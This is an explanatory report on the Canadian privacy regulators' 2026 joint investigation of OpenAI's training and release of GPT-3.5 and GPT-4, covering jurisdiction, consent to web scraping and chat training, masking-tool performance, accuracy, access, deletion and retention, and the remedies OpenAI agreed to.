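# The Canadian privacy regulators' joint investigation of OpenAI's ChatGPT

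## What did the four privacy regulators investigate, and did Canadian law apply?

On May 6, 2026, four Canadian privacy regulators reported that OpenAI had broken federal and provincial privacy law in training and releasing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the language models behind early versions of ChatGPT. The federal commissioner accepted OpenAI's later measures as a remedy, provided the company carries them out. British Columbia and Alberta treated the violations as unresolved, and Quebec accepted the measures on only some issues.

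The regulators explain their reasoning in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, answers questions and writes text on request. According to OpenAI, it had several million monthly users and several hundred thousand paying subscribers in Canada by January 2024.

### How the case began

In April 2023 one person complained to the federal privacy commissioner (OPC) that OpenAI had collected, used and disclosed their personal information without consent. The OPC announced an investigation on April 4, according to the Ontario Bar Association's *AI Innovation Meets Privacy Regulation*. In May it closed that complaint and opened a new investigation on its own initiative. Three provincial regulators also opened investigations on their own initiative, under their own laws: Quebec's Commission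 d'accès à l'information (CAI) and the information and privacy commissioners of British Columbia (OIPC-BC) and Alberta (OIPC-AB). The new investigations widened the case from one complainant's data to OpenAI's handling of personal information across Canada. The four regulators worked jointly to pool their expertise and avoid duplicating work for themselves and OpenAI.

After gathering evidence, the regulators sent OpenAI a Preliminary Report with findings and recommendations. OpenAI replied that it already complied in most respects and described new privacy measures, which it had applied only to later models. By the time the final report appeared, three years after the complaint, OpenAI had retired GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models the breaches concern. The disagreement over remedies is therefore largely about later models, which the regulators never tested.

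### Four laws, unequal powers

The federal privacy law for businesses is the *Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act* (PIPEDA, 2000). Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta have their own laws that count as "substantially similar" to it. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* attributes the regulators' different conclusions to differences between these statutes.

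| Regulator | Law | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| Federal commissioner (OPC) | PIPEDA | Non-binding recommendations; can apply to the Federal Court |
| Quebec (CAI) | Quebec's Private Sector Act | Binding orders; administrative monetary penalties |
| British Columbia (OIPC-BC) | Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA-BC) | Binding orders |
| Alberta (OIPC-AB) | Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA-AB) | Binding orders |

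The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC), unlike its provincial counterparts, can only make recommendations, according to a footnote in the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), the provincial edition of the same report. Getting a binding result under PIPEDA requires going to court, and the OPC's *How to apply for a Federal Court hearing under PIPEDA* explains that either a complainant or the OPC can do so in certain circumstances. A complainant has one year from the sending of the commissioner's report to apply, though the court can extend that period. The Government of Canada's text of section 14 applies the same rule to complaints that the commissioner starts. The court can then order an organization to act or stop acting, award damages, or require the organization to publish a notice of its corrective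 steps, according to a witness before a parliamentary committee in a transcript on openparliament.ca (2016).

Fines differ even more. PIPEDA allows them only for obstructing the commissioner or knowingly breaching a few listed provisions, which do not include the rules on consent and appropriate purposes. The maximum is $100,000, according to the text reproduced in ProteusCyber's *Offence and punishment*. Alberta's maximum for an organization is also $100,000, according to the law firm Carscallen LLP. Quebec's is $25 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, according to Mondaq's summary of the recent reform, *Does the implementation of Law 25 present any challenges for your business*. In May 2026 all four regulators made only recommendations, although the CAI left open the possibility of orders later.

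### How OpenAI trained the models

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each consist of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that capture how words and parts of words (tokens) go together in different contexts. OpenAI set those weights in two stages.

In pre-training, the model processes trillions of words and learns to predict the next token in a sentence. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), more than 99% of this text came from publicly accessible sources, meaning pages that anyone can open without a login or payment. OpenAI licensed the rest from media outlets, a large stock image vendor and specialist sources. Some of the web text came from existing collections such as Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of more than 250 billion web pages.

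OpenAI also has its own crawler, GPTBot, which website owners can block. According to a footnote in the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's edition, GPTBot launched in August 2023, after OpenAI had collected most of the public data for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Blocking it therefore could not have prevented most of that collection. The regulators nonetheless list GPTBot among the ways OpenAI gathered training data for the two models. Since OpenAI had introduced both by March 2023, GPTBot could only have gathered data for later updates to them.

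Fine-tuning then adjusts the model's behaviour. Human trainers, both employees and contractors, write sample prompts with ideal answers for the model to imitate. They also rank several answers to the same prompt, and a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback adjusts the model's weights toward the kind of answer they prefer. OpenAI also used a subset of users' chats for fine-tuning, after detaching them from accounts and running a third-party filter to remove personal identifiers. Account holders could opt out, and OpenAI excluded business customers' chats by default.

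When a user enters a prompt, the model uses these weights to generate its answer one token at a time. It does not look up the answer in a database of facts, so OpenAI has no entry about a person that it can open and correct.

OpenAI acknowledged that each of its sources (the web, licensed data, chats and trainers' conversations) may contain personal information, but called its collection incidental to gathering a large and varied body of text. It argued that removing all personal information would be neither feasible nor desirable, because a model has to learn how such details fit into a sentence. The regulators accepted that OpenAI did not exclusively target personal information, but rejected the word "incidental" because of the amounts involved. In the CAI's view, Quebec's law applied either way, because OpenAI had in fact collected the information.

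### What the regulators examined and what they could not see

The regulators limited the case to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models that ran ChatGPT when the investigation began. They left out later models, OpenAI's image and video generators, and products its customers build with its technology. The case also excluded copyright, which is not a privacy matter, though newspapers, writers and artists have sued OpenAI over it. In the full report, the regulators wrote that their findings "may still be relevant" to other products if OpenAI develops them in a similar way. The *Overview* omits both the "may" and the condition. The full report's more cautious wording is better supported, because the four offices did not test the newer models.

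Within those limits they asked whether OpenAI:

1. handled personal information for appropriate purposes, and collected only what those purposes required;
2. obtained valid consent;
3. was open about its practices;
4. took reasonable steps to make what ChatGPT generates about people accurate enough for its intended use;
5. gave people the means to see and correct their information;
6. had proper rules for keeping and destroying it;
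7. met its duty of accountability for the information under its control.

Most of the evidence came from OpenAI. Its lawyers filed extensive written submissions, including the results of internal evaluations, and investigators interviewed several of its employees in San Francisco, at the OPC's offices in Gatineau and online. The regulators also tested ChatGPT in the OPC's laboratory from November 2023 to May 2024, where staff used it as an ordinary member of the public would. Staff created accounts, noted what warnings about accuracy appeared and how often, downloaded data with the export tool, and tried to work out whom OpenAI treats as a public figure. The regulators used press articles and outside studies for context and illustration, not as evidence for the findings.

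The investigators also asked to examine OpenAI's systems, but OpenAI refused, citing security, confidentiality and operational considerations. The investigators therefore could not inspect the training data or directly assess how well OpenAI's filters had worked. They did not learn the exact size of the datasets, and they could not verify the figure of under 1% for licensed data. The CAI added that OpenAI's submissions did not fully establish which websites the data came from.

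This gap weakens the findings against OpenAI less than it weakens the points on which the regulators gave it credit. The regulators had to infer that the training data contained sensitive information, but the inference is strong. OpenAI confirmed that it had not screened out social media or websites aimed at children, and trillions of words from such a lightly filtered internet almost certainly include health details and political opinions. The evidence for the remedy is weaker. In accepting OpenAI's measures, the OPC relied heavily on the company's newer masking tool, which is meant to find and hide identifying details of private individuals before training, and the evidence that the tool works consists of OpenAI's own evaluations.

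### OpenAI's objections to Canadian jurisdiction

OpenAI is a Delaware company based in San Francisco. It argued that Canadian law could not govern anything it did before ChatGPT became available in Canada on November 30, 2022, because until then it had no establishment, employees or other substantial link to the country. But PIPEDA applies to foreign organizations where there is a "real and substantial connection" to Canada. In *A.T. v. Globe24h.com* (2017), the Federal Court held that a website can have such a connection without any physical presence in the country.

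OpenAI's link to Canada is clear for the period after ChatGPT's launch because the company has Canadian users and subscribers, its terms of service apply to them, and personal information crosses the border in both directions. For the earlier period, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners relied on OpenAI's use of personal information about people in Canada or from Canadian sources to help develop ChatGPT. They considered that development inseparable from the commercial service that followed. OpenAI had also kept the datasets and was still training models on them. OpenAI would probably find this continuing use harder to challenge as a basis for jurisdiction, since it does not depend on when the company entered the Canadian market. The CAI also reasoned that an invasion of privacy occurs where the affected person lives, which is Quebec for Quebec residents.

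OpenAI also contended that the laws do not cover answers that people generate for personal or domestic purposes. The exemptions for such purposes in PIPEDA and the British Columbia and Alberta statutes apply only to individuals, and only when the purpose is exclusively personal or domestic. They may well cover someone who uses ChatGPT to draft a family letter, but they do not cover OpenAI, which sells subscriptions and charges businesses for access to its models.

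The objection specific to British Columbia had more support in the wording of the law. PIPA-BC does not apply where "the federal Act applies" to the same collection, use or disclosure, so OpenAI argued that the OIPC-BC and the OPC could not both have jurisdiction. In response, the OIPC-BC relied on a 2004 federal order that exempts organizations from PIPEDA for what they do within the province. PIPA-BC governs that activity, and PIPEDA governs what crosses the provincial border. The OIPC-BC considered OpenAI's reading contrary to the way the two laws fit together, because the provincial commissioner would lose all authority whenever the federal one stepped in. The division is clear in principle but harder to apply to web scraping, where it is not obvious which acts take place "within" a province.

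The British Columbia Court of Appeal had confirmed the OIPC-BC's role in a joint investigation in a 2026 case against Clearview AI. When the report came out, an application to appeal that case to the Supreme Court of Canada was pending. The Supreme Court had also heard, but not yet decided, Facebook's appeal in a case where the Federal Court had accepted the same sharing of jurisdiction.

OpenAI also made an alternative argument that would have exempted most of its training data from Quebec's Private Sector Act. The Act excludes journalistic, historical or genealogical material collected, kept, used or communicated "for the legitimate information of the public". OpenAI argued that this exclusion covers training a general-purpose model because training is an expressive activity that widens access to knowledge, and because a broad reading would respect the constitutional protection of free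 expression.

The CAI agreed that some of the data could qualify for the exception, such as datasets from recognized news publishers, but refused to extend it to training in general. It used a test from *Globe24h*, under which a journalistic activity must aim to inform a community about issues it values, involve original production, and follow a discipline meant to give an accurate and fair account. Not everything on the web meets that standard, and in the CAI's view the models' answers don't either, because ChatGPT responds to what individual users ask, assembles sentences from statistical patterns without editorial judgment, and is of uncertain accuracy. That reasoning is more persuasive about the answers than about the training data, since the nature of the answers does not change the character of the news articles used in training. The CAI dealt with the articles separately, by requiring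 a case-by-case assessment.

The CAI also declined to weigh freedom of expression. It held that whether the exception covers a given set of facts is a matter of interpreting the Act and leaves the regulator no discretion to balance competing values. The other three regulators did consider freedom of expression when judging whether OpenAI's purposes were appropriate. In Quebec, OpenAI may still claim the exception for particular material, such as a newspaper's archive, but not for its licensed data as a whole, because the CAI did not know exactly who all the suppliers were or where their information had come from.

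## Was it lawful to train ChatGPT on personal information from the web and from users' chats?

The regulators concluded that OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 unlawfully. All four found that it had taken too much personal information from the web and could not show valid consent for using it. They considered training on users' chats proportionate, but faulted how OpenAI had told users about it. They disagreed about whether OpenAI could lawfully train later models in much the same way.

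### A legitimate purpose, but too much data

Even with consent, PIPEDA, PIPA-BC and PIPA-AB require a purpose that a reasonable person would consider appropriate, and Quebec's Private Sector Act requires a serious and legitimate purpose and collection limited to what is necessary. To apply these rules, the regulators considered how sensitive the information was, whether OpenAI had a real need for it, whether its method worked, and whether a less intrusive one would have been enough.

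The regulators accepted that OpenAI's purpose, building a chatbot, meets a legitimate need and that language models are good at tasks such as summarizing and translating. The CAI also accepted OpenAI's argument that a model has to learn from personal details, partly so that it can recognize and refuse requests for private information.

The web collection failed the legal test because OpenAI filtered out so little. The company removed duplicates, pirated material and harmful content such as hate speech and, from GPT-4 onward, some sites that compile personal information. It very likely left in social media, children's sites and discussion forums. People on forums write a great deal about one another and are often wrong.

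OpenAI defended training ChatGPT on personal information by arguing that the training text is not indexed by person, that the model processes it as numerical tokens, and that nobody uses it to build profiles. It also argued that no less intrusive method existed, because models learn how people talk from casual exchanges and synthetic (computer-generated) text could not yet replace real text.

The regulators answered by pointing to the masking tool that OpenAI later developed. They reasoned that, with "innovation and forethought", OpenAI could have trained the earlier models less intrusively at a comparable cost. This is the weakest step in their argument, since a tool that works today does not prove that OpenAI could have built one in 2022. But their conclusion does not depend on that step. OpenAI could have left out children's sites and, for GPT-3.5, the sites that compile personal information,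 without any new technology. The regulators' recommendation to stop collecting from social media and forums also requires no new technology, though following it might make the models worse at informal language.

OpenAI also said it knew of no Canadian case in which a commissioner had accepted an organization's purpose but ruled against its use of publicly accessible information. The regulators cited the OPC's decision on RateMDs, a website where patients review doctors, as an example of inappropriate practices serving an acceptable purpose.

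The regulators viewed training on users' chats more favourably than training on web data, and dismissed the part of the complaint about chats. OpenAI had detached the chats from accounts, filtered them, and told its human reviewers to exclude personal information. The filter missed things like opinions and personal characteristics, but the regulators considered the remaining risk proportionate to the benefit.

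### Why OpenAI could not infer consent to web scraping

Joint guidelines from the OPC, OIPC-BC and OIPC-AB generally call for express consent when information is sensitive, when its use falls outside people's reasonable expectations, or when a meaningful risk of significant harm remains. OpenAI had not asked the people whose information it scraped, so it relied on implied consent. It argued that it could not notify people it could not identify from raw text, that its published policies explained the practice, and that the benefits of AI and its own safeguards justified an opt-out. The regulators replied that consent is a core requirement and that new exceptions are up to Parliament and the provincial legislatures.

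The regulators held that OpenAI could not rely on implied consent for the health details, political opinions and other sensitive information that the web data must have contained. The licensed data might have included some too. For instance, a news article about an old criminal charge can reveal a person's health or ethnic origin.

The regulators' reasoning about what people would have expected is harder to answer. Someone who reviewed a product in 2012 could not have expected the review to be used to train a technology that did not yet exist. Other people did not post the information themselves, but a relative or former colleague wrote about them. People also lose control over scraped information, because they can edit or delete a social media profile but not the copy in a training dataset. OpenAI suggested that news coverage of ChatGPT may have led some people to its website, where they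 could learn about its practices. The regulators called this speculative and noted that OpenAI would already have collected the information by then.

The regulators also found that OpenAI had not given people a proper choice. An organization cannot require consent to something its service does not need, and ChatGPT does not need any particular person's data. People can ask OpenAI to filter their details out of future training, but it does so only if it can link those details to the person asking.

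OpenAI did not generally rely on the exception for "publicly available" information, though it suggested that the exception might cover some licensed news datasets. The regulators found that it did not cover most of the data. A public social media profile is accessible to anyone, but the regulations under each statute define "publicly available" much more narrowly. British Columbia's list of sources, for example, includes directories, registries and publications, but not social media or search engines.

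### The Clearview rulings

OpenAI cited a 2025 Alberta decision about Clearview AI, an American company that scraped photographs of faces for a facial recognition tool. In that decision, the Court of King's Bench said that people who post without privacy settings expect search engines to index their posts. OpenAI argued that the same reasoning applies to AI training. The regulators agreed that people have a lower expectation of privacy for such posts, but not that they have none. A search engine directs users to an existing page, whereas ChatGPT was a new and little-known service that composed new text, some of it false.

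The decision helps OpenAI less than that passage suggests, because Clearview lost. The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Judicial Reviews* (2021) records that the court upheld the commissioner's order. According to Mondaq's *Clearview AI v Alberta*, the court found the commissioner's narrow reading of "publicly available" reasonable, but found that parts of PIPA-AB breached the constitutional protection of free expression. The court therefore widened the exception to consent to cover what people themselves publish online without privacy settings, according to Blakes' *Alberta Court Expands Scope of the Publicly Available Exception to Consent Requirement*. The purpose must still be reasonable, and the wider exception does not cover what others post about someone.

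The Alberta ruling does not bind the federal commissioner, but it could still matter outside the province. Mondaq's *Alberta Privacy Law Unconstitutional* describes it as strong support for the view that PIPEDA's own exception is unconstitutional. If the courts agreed, OpenAI might not need consent under federal law for some of what people post about themselves.

Clearview's challenges stand at different stages:

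- **Alberta:** The regulator listed an appeal for October 9, 2026, and no decision appears to have followed by early December.
- **British Columbia:** The Court of Appeal upheld the provincial commissioner's decision on February 18, 2026, according to BLG's *Beyond BC* (2026). It accepted as reasonable the finding that the scraped images were not "publicly available", as Torkin Manes' *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* explains.
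- **Quebec:** The court had granted part of Clearview's request for confidentiality but had not ruled on the main challenge when Deeth Williams Wall's *Scraping the Surface* appeared.

### Chats: a single notice and a costly opt-out

OpenAI deals directly with ChatGPT's users and could have asked their permission to train on their chats. Instead, it told them in a short notice not to share sensitive information and warned that it might review their chats and use them for training. In the OPC's tests, the notice appeared once, when a user created an account. People using the version that requires no account, available from April 2024, saw it only after they had sent their first prompt and received an answer.

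The OPC, OIPC-BC and OIPC-AB found this insufficient. OpenAI needed express consent because many early users did not understand that their conversations could train a model or that a person might read them, and because some of what they typed was sensitive.

OpenAI pointed out that users could opt out and that a negligible number of Canadians had done so by October 2023. The regulators did not take this as evidence that users were content. At first, users had to contact support to opt out. OpenAI added an online form in February 2023 and an account setting in April 2023. Until April 2024, anyone who used the setting to keep their chats out of training also lost their chat history, which the regulators called a "deceptive design pattern". The option was also missing for some time for people using mobile browsers without an account, a fault OpenAI fixed in November 2025.

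The CAI was more lenient about the notice. It had provisionally found the information inadequate for all users, but changed its mind about account holders and app users after OpenAI showed that they had also seen a pop-up with links to fuller explanations. It still found a breach for people using the web version without an account, because the notice appeared after their first prompt.

### How well the masking tool works

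What OpenAI may do now depends heavily on its masking tool, which hides details such as names and phone numbers in web text, licensed data and chats. OpenAI says the tool uses context to tell private individuals from public figures and fictional characters, so it would mask a politician's home address but keep the office address. The tool does not remove opinions or personal characteristics themselves, but is meant to remove the identifiers that link them to someone.

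OpenAI gave the regulators results from PII-Masking-300k, a public benchmark of synthetic text. After fine-tuning on a small part of the benchmark, the tool found 98–99% of the personal information, with a false positive rate of 3–6%. OpenAI also ran it on 80,000 synthetic chat excerpts and reported substantial agreement with human annotators.

At that rate, the tool would miss between 10,000 and 20,000 identifiers in text containing one million. If the false positive rate means the share of masked items that were not personal, the tool would also hide roughly 30,000 to 63,000 harmless items. Those errors deprive the model of some information but do not expose anyone.

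Two weeks before the regulators reported, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for Privacy Filter, a free tool for the same job. OpenAI said in its release announcement that it uses a fine-tuned version in its own work. Neither OpenAI nor the regulators identify Privacy Filter as the masking tool in the case, but the two are probably closely related, since their scores on the same benchmark are nearly identical. Privacy Filter found 98% of the personal information, and 94–97% of what it flagged was correct.

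The model card also reports harder tests, including one in which OpenAI varied whether synthetic English examples gave a clue to what an identifier was, such as "this is my home landline number". The table shows the share of personal information that Privacy Filter found.

| Type of information | No clue | Clue before | Clue after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Names | 88.5% | 99.4% | 95.5% |
| Phone numbers | 31.8% | 91.9% | 57.4% |
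| Addresses | 21.4% | 41.4% | 36.8% |
| All eight categories | 58.4% | 86.3% | 70.5% |

At the overall rate without clues, about 416,000 of the million identifiers would get through. This isn't an estimate for OpenAI's actual training data, because the examples are artificial and the internal version may perform better. But it shows how much the result depends on the text, and web pages are messier than benchmark text.

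The filter also looks for only eight categories of personal information, which cover identifiers such as names, addresses and account numbers, but not health conditions or beliefs. If a post says that the only dentist in a named village has depression, removing the name does not make the dentist anonymous. OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter is not "an anonymization, compliance, or safety guarantee".

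### Why the regulators parted

The OPC accepted that the masking tool, together with measures such as training models to refuse requests for private details, would significantly reduce the private information in training data. It also considered OpenAI's promises to explain its practices more clearly. The OPC concluded that people are now more likely to expect AI companies to train on publicly accessible information, because far more people use chatbots, search engines often display AI-written summaries, and the public better understands how companies train such systems. It cited a Supreme Court decision that statutes can evolve with technology.

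It conceded that future datasets would still include some private individuals' information, including old posts and posts by others. But it thought this might be a small subset, and weighed it against freedom of expression and businesses' need to use data. It therefore allowed OpenAI to rely on implied consent for future models, for both web data and chats, and declared the consent issue conditionally resolved. The law firm MLT Aikins, in *Canadian privacy regulators release landmark joint investigation findings on OpenAI's ChatGPT*, cautions other companies that changing social norms would not have been enough without real safeguards.

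British Columbia and Alberta could not follow this route because section 8 of each statute sets fixed conditions:

- **Implicit consent (PIPA-BC):** The purpose must be obvious to a reasonable person, and the individual must voluntarily provide the information to the organization for that purpose.
- **Deemed consent (PIPA-AB):** The individual must voluntarily provide the information to the organization for the purpose, and it must be reasonable to do so.
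- **Notice consent (both):** The organization must give the individual an understandable notice and a reasonable chance to decline. The individual must not have declined, and the use must be reasonable given how sensitive the information is.

A person who posts on a hiking forum gives information to the forum, not to OpenAI, in order to discuss hiking. OpenAI sends that person no notice. Better masking and greater public familiarity with AI don't change these facts, so the two regulators left the issue unresolved. They concluded that OpenAI "cannot obtain" consent for scraped data under their laws, but declined to rule on later models that they had not examined. A later model seems unlikely to meet the conditions if OpenAI still scrapes its data.

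The CAI focused on what people had been told when a website first collected their information. Quebec's law generally requires consent when a company obtains personal information from a third party, and the CAI treated most scraping as third-party collection. It accepted that a website's terms could give users clear enough notice that others might collect their posts for AI training. But OpenAI had to check this, and if it was in doubt about a third party's post, it should not collect the information. It also had to check that information about children under 14 had not appeared without a parent's consent. OpenAI could not show that it had made these checks. The CAI found the company's current contracts and checks for licensed data reasonable.

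### Quebec's rule on default settings

Training on chats raises a separate problem under section 9.1 of Quebec's Private Sector Act. Since September 22, 2023, the section has required companies that offer the public a technological product with privacy settings to set them to the highest level of confidentiality by default. ChatGPT's setting for training on chats, labelled "Improve the model for everyone", was on unless the user switched it off.

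OpenAI argued that section 9.1 did not apply because "confidentiality" concerns disclosure to outsiders, and training is an internal use. It also argued that training is a secondary use that other exceptions in the Act allow without consent, and that users had actively agreed by clicking "continue" and accepting its terms.

The CAI rejected each point. It said that section 9.1 applies when a company collects information, before any secondary use, and that clicking "continue" lets people choose whether to use ChatGPT, but not whether to use it with the more intrusive setting. To interpret confidentiality, it cited a ministerial memorandum that described privacy settings as "primarily" about sharing data, and so not only about sharing. It added that training can lead to disclosure if a model repeats something from one user's chat to another user.

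OpenAI's reading has some support, because the same memorandum explains the rule mainly in terms of who can access information. But the Act's English version uses the term "privacy settings", which naturally fits a switch that controls whether a company may reuse someone's conversations. The CAI recommended that OpenAI turn off training on users' chats by default.

### Is implied consent a fiction?

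On the day of the report, Teresa Scassa (2026), a law professor at the University of Ottawa, criticized the OPC's solution in *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings*. She wrote that implied consent can be a convenient fiction but here "moves closer to fantasy". In her view, the OPC was using implied consent as a substitute for "legitimate interests", a ground for using data without consent that exists in European law but not in PIPEDA. She criticized the outdated statute more than the commissioner.

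Her objection is strongest for old posts and posts by other people. Public expectations in 2026 are weak evidence of what someone agreed to in 2012, and a person whose neighbour wrote about them has done nothing to imply agreement. Safeguards make the use less harmful, but they are not evidence of consent. OpenAI also masks the text only after collecting it and keeps the unfiltered version, and PIPEDA requires consent for collecting personal information as well as for using it.

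The case for the OPC's approach is mainly practical, and Scassa herself stresses it. The OPC secured changes with OpenAI's cooperation and probably avoided litigation, using a law that had "long passed its best-by date". Since the OPC cannot issue orders, refusing the settlement could have meant years in court with no certain result. White reports in *Probe finds ChatGPT's model training violated Canada's federal, provincial privacy laws* that federal commissioner Philippe Dufresne said the measures would "significantly limit the personal information" used to train new models. OpenAI disagreed with the findings but was conciliatory in public. Its spokesperson Shane Bauer told reporters that the company cares "very deeply about protecting our users' privacy", according to paNOW, and OpenAI said its new blog post for Canadian users followed "a collaborative process".

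These are good reasons for accepting a settlement, but they do not show that anyone consented. In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada regarding a joint investigation*, Dufresne also said the case reinforces the need to modernize privacy law. But a newer law would not necessarily favour OpenAI. Quebec's is the only one of these statutes to have been reformed recently and, as Scassa points out, it was the least favourable to the company.

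## What did the regulators find on accuracy, access, deletion and retention, and what did OpenAI agree to change?

The regulators also found that OpenAI had failed on openness, accuracy, individual rights, retention and accountability, although the CAI made no finding on openness or accuracy. OpenAI disputed the findings but promised changes, the last of which are due by November 6, 2026. The promises satisfied the OPC, but they are narrower than what the four regulators first recommended.

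### Vague descriptions of the training data

The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta and its partners found OpenAI's privacy policy and help pages easy to reach and generally plain. But the help page on training said only that the models learned from public information on the internet, licensed information, and information from users and trainers. Readers might not realize that this could include their own old blog comments or what someone else had written about them on a forum. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 also withheld all details of how the company had built the dataset. OpenAI had no French privacy policy until May 2024.

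OpenAI replied that its descriptions matched industry practice, and that more detail would burden developers without much helping people exercise their rights. The OPC agreed that OpenAI didn't need to list every source, but wanted a clear overview of the main categories. OpenAI then agreed to explain that it uses content "such as blogs or other public posts". This is an improvement, but the phrase still doesn't mention social media or forums, the sources that concerned the regulators most.

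### How accurate was ChatGPT about people?

PIPEDA requires personal information to be as accurate as necessary for its purpose. OpenAI described its purpose as generating relevant text by predicting the next word, which would set a low standard for accuracy. The regulators looked instead at what OpenAI allows people to do with ChatGPT. A mistake in a wedding speech may matter little, but OpenAI's policies also let an employer use ChatGPT to help assess job applicants, as long as a human reviews the decision. A false statement about an applicant could keep them from getting the job.

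OpenAI had never measured how accurate GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were about people. It had tested them in nine areas, such as history, science and code, and the regulators calculated from the results that 20–50% of answers were wrong, depending on the model and subject. OpenAI objected that the tests did not represent overall accuracy and did not assess personal information. That is a fair objection to the number, but it also confirms that OpenAI released ChatGPT without knowing how often it was wrong about people. OpenAI also cited an outside study that found a 3% rate of invented content, but that study tested only how well models summarize a given document.

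OpenAI later began publishing tests that do cover people. In the first, PersonQA, the model answers questions about individuals without web access.

| Test | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nine subject areas | GPT-4 | 70–80% accurate |
| Nine subject areas | GPT-3.5 | 19 percentage points lower on average |
| PersonQA | gpt-oss-20b (lowest score) | 15.5% accurate |
| PersonQA | GPT-4.5 (highest score) | 70% accurate |
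| PersonQA | Average of tested models | 41% accurate |
| Biographies of notable people | GPT-5-Thinking | 3.7% errors; 1.0% with web search |
| Questions about people and other specific subjects | GPT-5-Thinking | 1.4% errors; 0.8% with web search |
| Questions about concepts | GPT-5-Thinking | 1.1% errors; 0.7% with web search |

The newest model in the table, GPT-5-Thinking, dates from August 2025, so the figures do not show how accurate ChatGPT is in December 2026. PersonQA scores also can't be compared directly with the GPT-5 error rates, because the tests use different questions and measures. OpenAI did compare two models on the newer tests, where GPT-5-Thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, an earlier model. But the biography test covers notable people, who appear in far more text than a local doctor does, so errors about less prominent people are probably more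 common.

The regulators also tested whether users could tell when an answer was unreliable. A permanent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes appeared in small grey type at the bottom of the page, away from the answer. Some answers carried their own warnings, but later answers in the same conversation often did not. In one test, ChatGPT wrongly said that an academic had worked on a research project, then confidently repeated the claim when the tester asked it to confirm. GPT-3.5 never gave sources. GPT-4 gave links when it searched the web, but those answers disclosed more personal information than GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions.

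The OPC and OIPC-AB found a breach of their accuracy rules. British Columbia's rule is narrower, so the OIPC-BC found a breach only where someone used an answer about a person to make a decision about them, or where OpenAI disclosed the answer to another organization. Quebec's rule applies only to information used to make a decision about a person, and the CAI did not have enough evidence that ChatGPT had used inaccurate information to do so.

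The OPC accepted OpenAI's remedy, which combines the masking tool, the published tests, web search with links to sources, and a promise to link to an article called "Does ChatGPT tell the truth?". In the GPT-5 results, web search cut errors in biographies by almost three-quarters. But ChatGPT does not search for every answer, and the OPC acknowledged that web search did not fully resolve its concerns.

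### Getting a copy of one's information

ChatGPT users can download their account details and chats with the "Export Data" tool, which sends them a link, valid for 24 hours, to a compressed folder. The regulators found that some of the files had names like "model_comparisons.json" and required technical skill to open and read. The export also did not show who else had received users' information or whether OpenAI had withheld anything. When users emailed OpenAI for more, it sent them back to the same tool, and only those who wrote again got an individual review. OpenAI has since improved its automatic reply to these emails and promised a more readable export with an explanation of how to challenge it.

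Getting information from the training data is much harder. OpenAI searches for a person only if it can verify a specific identifier, such as an email address or phone number. If someone has a common name and nothing else links them to the text, OpenAI will say only whether the name appears. It said that the data has no index of people, that each search needs custom engineering and a lot of computing power, and that the results could expose information about someone else with the same name.

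The regulators acknowledged that these difficulties are real, but found that OpenAI had not done enough, given how much information it had collected with so few safeguards. The OPC still accepted the current arrangement because the masking tool reduces how much personal information new models learn from, few people ask for access to training data, and information that OpenAI cannot link to one person might not legally count as that person's information.

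The small number of requests is weak support, because people rarely ask for data they do not know a company has. The regulators had rejected a similar argument from OpenAI about how few users opted out of having their chats used for training. The argument about identification is also incomplete, because a neighbour who reads the text knows which John Smith it describes, even though OpenAI may be unable to tell which John Smith is asking.

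### Why OpenAI cannot simply delete someone from a model

During training, OpenAI repeatedly adjusts billions of weights, and each adjustment builds on the earlier ones. The influence of a single web page spreads across the weights and mixes with the influence of all the other text. OpenAI keeps no record of which text changed which weights, and told the regulators that it cannot currently reverse the process for one person's information.

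Instead, OpenAI tries to control ChatGPT's output. When someone reports a false statement, the company checks that the information relates to that person, tests whether the model produces it, and considers whether the person is a public figure. It may then try to correct the model through fine-tuning. If that fails, it puts identifying details, such as the person's name, on a blocklist. Filters stop ChatGPT from responding when those details appear in a prompt or answer.

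OpenAI handles deletion requests in a similar way, and also filters the person's verified details out of future training. Canadian privacy laws contain no explicit right to deletion, but people can withdraw consent, and companies must not keep personal information longer than they need it. OpenAI may refuse to remove information about public figures, and generally decides who is one by checking whether they have a Wikipedia page. The regulators did not get enough evidence to judge how well or how fairly this works.

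A blocklist is a crude substitute for correction because it can suppress true statements along with the false one. OpenAI has since developed a way to block single details about public figures while leaving the rest available. It can also prompt ChatGPT to search the web when a user asks about someone who has requested a correction. The OPC considered these measures adequate, but they depend on OpenAI linking the information to the person making the request. People it cannot match get neither a correction nor a block, and OpenAI gave the regulators no figures on how often it can make the match.

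### Keeping raw web data indefinitely

OpenAI had no formal policy on keeping and deleting personal information while the regulators were gathering evidence, though it had set some time limits. It generally deleted chats within 30 days after a user closed an account or turned off chat history, and it stored the chats it used for training for up to three years. It had no schedule for deleting raw data from the web, which it kept for as long as it needed it to train new models. OpenAI said researchers needed this data to repeat earlier training runs, audit the data and improve the filters.

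The regulators pointed out that this raw data probably includes pages that have since been corrected or taken down. It may also include the adult sites and collections of personal details that OpenAI filters out before training. A breach could therefore expose much more than the data used to train the models.

OpenAI now has a formal policy and retention periods for users' data. For web data, it has criteria rather than fixed periods. Once it no longer needs a dataset for training or for repeating earlier work, it moves the data to a restricted archive as a historical record for research. The OPC accepted this for future datasets that OpenAI collects lawfully, provided the company keeps the archive separate from model development, continues to honour people's rights over the data, and regularly reviews whether it still needs each dataset. None of OpenAI's listed commitments requires it to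 destroy the raw data behind GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which it collected without valid consent.

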